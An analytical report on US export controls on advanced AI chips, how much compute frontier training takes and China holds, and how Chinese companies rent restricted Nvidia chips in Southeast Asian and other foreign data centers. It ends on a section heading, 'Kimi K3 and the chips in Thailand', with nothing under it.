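# Can embargoed states build frontier AI with foreign help despite chip controls?

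## What do the chip bans forbid, and which states do they bind?

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under a US arms embargo. Under these export controls, sellers need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For most embargoed buyers, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means applicants should expect a refusal. The United States wants to keep those states, especially their militaries and intelligence services, from developing frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable available at the time.

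Instead of buying chips, a company in Beijing or Moscow can rent them in a foreign data center, work with a foreign partner that owns some, or start from a model that someone else has trained. How much this help can achieve depends first on what the controls cover.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a program made up of a huge number of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how developers make one. They first design the architecture, which fixes the operations and their arrangement, and write it into code. At this stage the model's outputs are largely meaningless. Developers then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts numerical parameters, called weights, to make the next outputs slightly better. After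 enough rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

An ordinary processor carries out a few streams of instructions very quickly. An AI chip, typically a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the US company Nvidia, carries out thousands of multiplications at once. This suits training because most of the multiplications within a step do not depend on one another. A single chip would still take far too long to train a frontier model, so developers link many thousands into clusters. Running a finished model uses the same arithmetic but does not adjust the weights. One answer takes very little computing power compared with training, but a service with millions of users also needs a great many chips. A state that obtains a good model from abroad therefore still needs chips to use it widely.

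Building a frontier model takes computing power ("compute"), skilled researchers, data, and existing models to build on or learn from. Export controls on chips act directly only on compute. Researchers can move or collaborate at a distance, and much of the data is on the open internet. BIS argued that architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than a new set of weights is to train, and that leading developers had increased the compute behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude over a decade. It concluded that large chip clusters and finished weights were the two things worth controlling. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a developer without its own cluster cannot use someone else's.

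### Who counts as embargoed

US export regulations sort countries into lettered groups. Country Group D contains countries that raise security concerns, and its fifth column, D:5, lists those under a US arms embargo. The list comes from the State Department, whose version overrides BIS's table of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, wherever the two differ. China is in D:5, and for export purposes it includes Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela are also in D:5, along with much poorer states such as Haiti and Somalia. Macau, a Chinese territory, is not, so the chip rules name it separately and treat it the same way.

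A country's place on the D:5 list depends on US foreign policy toward it, not on the state of its AI industry. For example, the State Department lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, and BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed the country from D:5 on February 3, 2026. Many exports to Cambodia still need a license, according to *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, a note by the law firm Fenwick. The countries on the list also face different obstacles. The US Treasury administers a comprehensive embargo against Cuba and Iran, so chip sales there would face restrictions even without any rules about AI. China trades with the United States on a vast scale, and for Chinese companies the chip rules are often the main barrier.

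Since November 17, 2023, the license requirement has depended on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are shipped. Otherwise, a Chinese company could easily avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore to place the order. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a seller needs a license to supply advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to an entity if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in D:5 or Macau. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership, so the requirement still applies if there is a holding company in between.

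BIS published that guidance on May 31, 2026 because exporters had come to doubt whether the headquarters rule still applied. A broader rule of January 2025 had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new duties. In the guidance, BIS said the older duty had not lapsed. But the guidance came a year after the doubt arose, and it let bona fide data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

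The headquarters rule also depends on how well sellers know their customers. More than a year after the rule took effect, BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries to buy chips covered by US export law.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and many travel from Taiwan through server factories elsewhere in Asia to their final owner without entering the United States. US export law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The chip must also meet the performance thresholds that define an advanced chip, and the sale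 must involve a destination or buyer that the rule covers.

Nearly every plant that can make advanced chips relies on US software or equipment, so the test covers chips designed by non-US companies as well as Nvidia's. A Taiwanese or Malaysian seller may therefore need a US license to ship a server from one Asian country to another (a "reexport") or to transfer it to a new owner in the same country (an "in-country transfer"). BIS (2023) extended the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule to more destinations. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (BIS, 2024) added more foreign direct product rules, and Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that the advanced computing version has kept its worldwide scope. Although the US claims jurisdiction over these shipments, they don't pass through US ports where officials could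 inspect them, so compliance depends on foreign firms knowing the rule, checking the buyer and fearing the penalties.

### How the law measures a chip

Regulators use total processing performance (TPP) to separate advanced chips from ordinary ones. A chip's TPP is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits used for each number in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second.

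Take Nvidia's H200, which peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is

$$990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800.$$

The same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 1,980 × 8 again comes to roughly 15,800. The formula includes the bit length because a chip's rating would otherwise double or halve depending on the kind of number used to test it. The regulations, in the copy that CustomsMobile hosts, define the aggregate TPP of an export item as the sum of its individual chips' TPPs, so a thousand H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

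TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. It doesn't include how quickly the chip reads from its memory, which often limits how fast it can run a finished model.

### From the first controls to partial reopening

BIS imposed the first controls on October 7, 2022, and aimed them at China. They covered advanced chips and the machines that make them. BIS later said it had expected foreign militaries and intelligence services to use advanced AI for faster decision-making, logistics, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. BIS did not give the long notice that some in the industry wanted. A year later, it said a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire equipment and stockpile components.

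Much of the structure described above comes from the October 2023 revision. BIS simplified the technical test for chips, partly because of complaints that only a few specialists could understand it. The 2022 test had also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia had made the A800 and H800, which had slower links, for the Chinese market. The new test covered both. BIS also extended the controls from China and Macau to the rest of D:5 and, for some purposes, to other countries of concern. It introduced the headquarters rule and set a presumption of denial for applications involving D:5, Macau and companies based there, and a presumption of approval for most others. BIS described the package as closing loopholes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

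In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country, and it added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists license exceptions for 18 allies and partners and none for arms-embargoed countries. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and partner governments, announced that it would not enforce it. This changed little on paper for buyers in embargoed states, because the older presumption of denial still applied to them. But it removed the new license check on many third countries, where embargoed companies could use the chips or have them sent onward.

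The United States then partly relaxed its controls on China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. Applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to users in China or Macau moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is within those limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, is not. The United States also raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds at the time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

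Case-by-case review is not approval, and the applicant has to meet a long set of conditions to get even that far. The main ones are these:

- Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States for use there, with both sides measured in aggregate TPP.
- The sale must not delay any US customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US users.
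- The Chinese recipient must run know-your-customer checks, procedures that establish who its customers are, so that military users and other prohibited parties cannot reach the chips over a network.
- The applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is.
- If the recipient rents the chips out, weights trained on them may not go to any user whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
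- An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment on US territory.

The volume cap is looser than it may sound because it counts everything shipped since the chip first reached commercial customers in the United States. If US buyers had received a million H200s, half a million could go to China under the cap, even if those buyers had since switched to a faster chip.

The opening applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, so it does not help Russia, Iran or North Korea. BIS kept the presumption of denial for every other D:5 country, for shipments from one foreign country to another, and for subsidiaries of D:5 companies abroad. A Chinese company could therefore have an application for H200s in Shanghai considered on its merits, but expect a refusal for the same chips at its subsidiary in Singapore.

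### What the controls left out

All of these rules governed where a chip went and who owned the company that received it, and renting a chip changes neither. After May 2025, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could generally buy Nvidia chips for a data center in Malaysia without a US license. A developer in Shenzhen could then rent those chips, send its code and data over the network, train a model, and download the weights. Under the January 2026 policy, an operator in China could get H200s only if it screened its remote users and disclosed many of them. The Malaysian operator had access to better chips and faced no such licensing condition.

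BIS (2026) said that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use advanced US chips remotely, including through data centers outside the restricted countries, and that protections for remote access needed to come closer to those for physical shipment. The resulting rule of November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licenses where a data center supplies a significant volume of compute to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

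The controls left renting largely free, but earlier rental contracts may not all have complied with US law. The November rule contains assertions about the legal status of past deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable".

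## How much computing power does a frontier model take, and how much can China reach?

Training a frontier model in 2026 takes roughly 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), give or take a factor of several. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this in three months. China has many times that number of AI chips, of varying quality, and its companies rent more abroad. But most of the leading US laboratories have the equivalent of a million H100s or more, because they need computing power for much besides the final training run.

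### From operations to chips

The number of chips a training run needs depends on the size of the run, the speed of the chips and the time available:

$$N = \frac{C}{P \times u \times t}$$

Here C is the run's total FLOP, P is one chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is the average share of that peak the chip achieves, and t is the run's length in seconds.

The H100 first shipped in 2022 and peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as the newer H200. No chip sustains its peak for a whole run, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips. A share of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-tuned cluster. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs

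$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{(9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6})} \approx 32{,}000$$

chips, which together put in about 70 million chip-hours.

A developer willing to wait six months could do the same run with 16,000 chips. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the chips' peak speed, so it could also cut the count to about 16,000 if the model learns as well and the chips stay as busy. A badly tuned cluster that reaches only 20% of peak would need about 65,000. The formula also assumes the chips work as one machine. They have to exchange results constantly during training, so 32,000 H100s scattered across a hundred small data centers would achieve much less.

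### How firm is the figure of 10²⁶?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback, according to a clarification from Anthropic that the forum user backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*.

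"Most" allows exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models may be among them. In the same forum thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov considers a scenario in which Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses that a bigger model planned for 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's inferences from prices and published training curves. After Kaplan's post, Nesov halved an earlier estimate of the number of chips used for one line of Claude models, so the larger numbers could easily be too high as well.

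A second reservation is that a Chinese developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP with older methods and get a weaker model. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress, but the company has not published which new methods each Claude model used or how much each contributed, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Methods tend to spread, though, and once they do, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls for everyone.

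The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed that training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, one twenty-fifth of the chip-hours in the example above. The H800 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), Nick Corvino multiplies the disclosed figure by 1.5 because he believes Chinese laboratories have strong incentives to underreport, since a low number makes them look more efficient and less in need of chips. Even with his correction, about 1,900 chips could have done the run in 90 days.

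| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, as disclosed | 1,300 H800s |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, 8-bit | 16,000 H100s |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, 16-bit | 32,000 H100s |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 16-bit (Nesov's case for Fable 5) | 97,000 H100s |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 16-bit (Nesov's guess for a 2027 model) | 490,000 H100s |

All rows except the first assume that the chips run at 40% of peak.

### What a leading laboratory uses

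Laboratories use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert their totals into H100-equivalents (H100e). In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software.

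OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The median estimates are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones because the company has disclosed that its data centers could draw 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this capacity into chips using the power needs of Nvidia's hardware, and reaches a broadly similar figure from the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on rented computing in 2025. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because the researchers also had to guess how much of the parent company's fleet goes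 to the AI laboratory.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy less than 2% of OpenAI's chips for three months. About half of the rest went to serving ChatGPT and other products to around a billion users. The other half went to research and development, and Epoch AI found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Developers try out new architectures and training methods on small models first, and many of the ideas fail. A company with exactly 32,000 H100s could complete one run of this size but would have no chips left for experiments, so it would depend heavily on methods that others had published.

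### Counting China's chips

The supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, tries to count every chip that China had obtained or could use over a network. The total is about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

| Source of compute | Median, H100e | Range, H100e |
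|---|---|---|
| Rented or otherwise used abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most certain entry in the count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. These purchases also show how the controls shaped what China owns. Before October 2022, Chinese customers bought nearly 200,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. In the following year they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. After the October 2023 revision, Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s until April 2025. The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, so these chips total 224,000 H100e. The H100e measure doesn't count the H20's fast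 memory, which makes the chip good at running finished models. The count leaves out H200s sold under the January 2026 policy, because those orders were still in what ChinaTalk called regulatory limbo.

Zakaria estimated the number of smuggled chips by adding an outside estimate of 140,000 for 2024 to the result of his own simulation for 2025. The simulation draws random values for each uncertain input many thousands of times and records the spread of results. News of a single alleged $2.6 billion scheme raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for smuggling, 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, apparently without rented chips, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside China. The two totals are not fully independent, because Zakaria took much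 of his data on legal and Chinese-made chips from Epoch AI.

The range for the total also deserves some caution. The four low ends add up to about 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, so the published range almost exactly matches the case where every entry is too high or too low at once. If the errors were independent, the likely range for the total would be narrower. However, several of the inputs are guesses, and Zakaria is confident only that the figure is right within an order of magnitude.

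### Chinese-designed chips

Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the domestic entry, and chips from Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and smaller companies make up the rest. But these chips have relied on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor silicon from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

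Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s (880,000 H100e), less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship. Huawei's main constraint is memory. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory, which suits them to processing users' prompts, a stage of running a finished model that puts light demands on memory. Chinese suppliers can provide high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of the chips. If Huawei relied on those suppliers alone, its output would reach only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028.

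About 42,000 Ascend 910Cs could in theory do the 10²⁶ run in 90 days, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired 650,000. But Chinese developers have found Ascends hard to train on, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia chips when it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help. In an older survey of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, reported in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, over 90% had been trained on Western hardware. Chinese companies have since moved more work onto domestic chips, but they still choose Nvidia when they can get it. The 904,000 H100e is therefore less useful for training than 904,000 Nvidia H100s would be.

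### Checking the total against demand

Corvino approached the question from the other end and asked how many chips China's AI industry would need for the work it does. He and Zakaria compared notes only after finishing, and he also got about 2.8 million H100e. His steps were these:

- Chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses of finished models keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If 55% of the chips deployed for this are busy at a given time, China needs about 431,000.
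- Training and research take 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters work for four months of the year, and are busy 80% of that time, this requires about 128,000 more.
- Together these make about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of all China's AI chips are working at any moment, because many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve, and divides by that share.

The result depends heavily on the last step, which divides 558,000 chips by a share of 20%. A share of 10% would give a total of 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. This step also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests and between training runs. The chips working at an average moment would be the 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training, and dividing those by 20% gives a total of only about 1.4 million. The close match between the two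 halves of the ChinaTalk estimate is therefore weak evidence that 2.8 million is right, though a total between one and five million looks plausible on either method.

### Why rented computing is so hard to count

Chip purchases leave traces in sales figures, customs data and factory output. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia or the United States, the data center's owner still records them as its own assets, and usually only the owner and the customer know who is using them. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served companies based in China, and none would say. It says even less is known about the smaller specialist providers called neoclouds.

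Zakaria therefore had to estimate the 1.03 million from incomplete evidence. He gave each reported overseas cluster a range of possible sizes, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers based on tender documents and news reports, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is necessary because reporters surely miss some deals, but there is no good evidence for how large it should be. The largest single uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

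Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. For the lower figure, King added up the rentals that journalists have reported or companies have disclosed. For the upper one, she started from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and what US frontier laboratories use. The remaining 9 million is roughly the whole rental market, so Chinese companies could have rented that much only if nobody else had rented any. King thinks the true figure is likely to be near the lower end if the reports are accurate. Her lower bound differs from ChinaTalk's median by about 350,000 H100e, which is roughly what one would expect if only one of the two analysts allows for undiscovered deals.

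The effect of the rented chips depends on how many chips China is thought to have already. King calculates that the rented chips, on ChinaTalk's figure, would raise China's compute by at least 80%, which implies that the country has no more than about 1.3 million H100e. If it has 1.8 million, as ChinaTalk estimates, the increase is about 56%. In either case, the rented chips matter for more than their quantity, because many are recent Nvidia models that no Chinese company could buy.

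Contracts are also poor evidence of current use, because some of the capacity they cover does not exist yet. Much of the computing planned for Southeast Asia will go to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). All of these estimates date from before November 2026, when BIS began to require licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies.

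Latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese developers from using the overseas chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. During training, the time-sensitive traffic is between chips in the same data center. A developer in Beijing only has to send in code and data and collect the weights, and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly affects that. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on the article, and suggested that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were the bigger obstacle. Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest models.

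### What China could train

A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP is well within China's reach. The 116,000 H800s that Chinese companies bought legally before October 2023 could do more than three such runs at once, if enough of them were in the same clusters and free of other work. According to King, the reported license cap for one Chinese customer is 75,000 H200s, which could do two runs at once. By Corvino's estimate, one run would use about a quarter of the computing that all Chinese developers use for training in a year. That would be a heavy but possible commitment for one company, and renting a cluster abroad would let it keep doing its other work at home.

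If Nesov is right about the 2027 model, training it would take about 490,000 H100s for 90 days, more than all the foreign chips China has legally bought. A developer would need a few very large clusters of modern chips, or would have to train for much longer. It's unclear how far above 10²⁶ a Chinese company could go today, because the available estimates give chip totals but mostly don't show how many chips are in the same cluster.

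Matching a leading laboratory's total compute is harder still. All of China's 2.8 million H100e would equal about 1.6 times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but less than half the combined fleets of the five largest US laboratories. China's chips also serve video feeds, surveillance systems and dozens of competing AI developers. Corvino's training pool of 128,000 H100e covers five major laboratories, ten mid-sized ones and several state bodies, while OpenAI alone devoted about 870,000 to research and development. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Corvino based his on estimated need and Epoch AI counts available capacity, but the sevenfold gap is too large to be explained by that difference.

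The gap was also growing in 2026. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold again in 2026. That would take OpenAI to about 7 million H100e by the end of the year, two and a half times ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Huawei's 880,000 for 2026 would be far too few to keep pace. Much of Huawei's recent production has also relied on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out within the year. After that, any rapid growth in China's computing power would have to come mostly from imported chips, lawful or smuggled, and from data centers abroad.

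## How do Chinese companies train on restricted chips in other countries?

Chinese companies that train models abroad usually lease the chips from a foreign owner. Such leases generally needed no US license before November 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest models this way, and Tencent has leased enough chips to complete a training run of about 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

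### One lease, from California to Jakarta

The case with the most public detail is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced how it gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Nvidia first sold the chips to Aivres, a US company that builds AI servers, according to *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Tom's Hardware's account of the investigation.

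Aivres resold the servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, which paid about $100 million for 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips in total. Indosat completed the purchase only after INF Tech had signed a contract as its customer. The Journal's sources said Aivres had found INF Tech for Indosat. The racks were in place at Indosat's Jakarta site by October 2025. Indosat owns and houses the chips, while INF Tech uses them over the network.

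PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the same servers arrived in China, which would have required a US license. That seems to be a mistake, because Tom's Hardware places them in Jakarta, and *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) also describes INF Tech using them remotely through an Indonesian data center.

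Some of the participants had connections that might worry US officials. The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2023 over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. But INF Tech, Fudan and Indosat were not on the Entity List. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received the chips.

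After leasing the chips, the customer can send its training data to them over a network or carry it there by plane. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and had rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it. If each server had eight chips, as is common, they would have had about 2,400 chips. The trained model's weights are files, so the customer can download them or take them home on a drive.

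Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that a company in China cannot import the restricted chips but "can export your data to train your model" and then import the result. He has a commercial interest in the practice because GDS holds a quarter of DayOne, which runs data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

### Why the law allowed it

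Each step in the arrangement fell outside the license requirements for a different reason:

| Step | Why it generally needed no US license before November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A non-Chinese company buys the chips | The headquarters rule applied only if the buyer or its ultimate parent was from an embargoed state, and after May 2025 BIS did not require a license for most other buyers in Southeast Asia |
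| The owner installs and runs them | The chips stay with the same owner in the same country |
| A Chinese company leases computing time | BIS controlled shipments of goods and had set no license requirement for this service |
| The customer sends in code and data | The chip controls did not cover a Chinese company's own data |
| The customer takes out the weights | BIS never enforced its January 2025 control on weights |

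According to Morrison Foerster, BIS deleted the weights control altogether in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted large rentals.

Asia Times cites industry experts who say Chinese firms can either buy computing power in Southeast Asia or install their own server cabinets there. Under the headquarters rule, a firm that installs its own cabinets still needs a license to acquire advanced Nvidia chips for them. Even a Chinese company that leases a whole building may therefore need someone else to be the genuine owner of the chips inside.

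The INF Tech deal is closer to a violation than the table suggests, because Indosat had INF Tech as a customer before it bought the servers. BIS's May 2026 guidance describes the headquarters rule as covering exports "to" companies from embargoed states, but also chips that are "for" them. One could argue that Indosat's servers were for INF Tech from the start. Lawyers who spoke to the Journal thought the deal complied with the rules, and that was probably the more common reading at the time. Still, companies that relied on that reading face some legal risk because of the November rule's contested assertions about past deployments.

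A former US assistant secretary of commerce told the Journal that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the customers as well as the exporter. PC Gamer quotes the official as saying that without the rule, the government was leaving companies "to do their own due diligence". Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said his company applied the same regulatory checks to American and Chinese customers. INF Tech could have passed those checks even if they worked as intended, because no rule required Indosat to turn it away.

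### What Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rent

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia in 2025, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times, whose report appears in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. They said such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. Neither company responded to the Financial Times' request for comment.

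The report doesn't give chip counts or the share of training that took place abroad. Tan goes further and writes that the two companies seem to have relied primarily on Southeast Asian chips for their most advanced models. That is plausible, but two anonymous sources are weak evidence for it. ByteDance's suppliers include Oracle, which operates the Johor cluster in ChinaTalk's count, and Aolani Cloud.

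In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips, according to Tan. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that peak, 15,000 of them could do about 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is roughly enough for one frontier training run if they all work together. It's unclear whether Tencent has used the chips this way.

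The rental price comes to $80,000 a chip, while Indosat paid about $43,000 a chip for its hardware. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the rental price also has to cover electricity, the building, staff and the owner's profit. Still, a company renting for several years appears to pay well over the cost of the chips, and it owns none of the hardware at the end.

DeepSeek is an exception. People familiar with the company told the Financial Times that it trained its models in China on a large cluster of Nvidia chips it had assembled before the US bans, and that it was working with Huawei on Chinese replacements. But a US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, possibly breaching export controls, as Chiacu reported for Reuters.

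### Was INF Tech's cluster too small?

Tan reports an argument that any single customer's chip rentals may pose only a modest problem. According to this argument, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt existing frontier models but were "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train new ones, which implies that it had at most a hundredth of the chips it needed.

The training-compute formula gives a much smaller one. In 90 days at 40% of peak, the Jakarta cluster could perform

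$$2{,}304 \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, or about a sixth of a 10²⁶ run. INF Tech could finish the run in about 18 months, or nine if it trained with 8-bit numbers and kept the chips as busy. That is too slow to keep up with the best laboratories, but it isn't a hundredfold shortfall. The cluster could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's disclosed training run in about three weeks.

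The claim holds up better against other comparisons. Nesov's guess for a large 2027 model, 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is about 90 times what INF Tech's cluster of about 5,200 H100e can do in 90 days. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was more than 300 times the size of the cluster. A single lease of this size therefore could not sustain a frontier laboratory. It could train a respectable model from scratch, though, and six or seven times as many chips, about the size of Tencent's deal, would bring it to the frontier.

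### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

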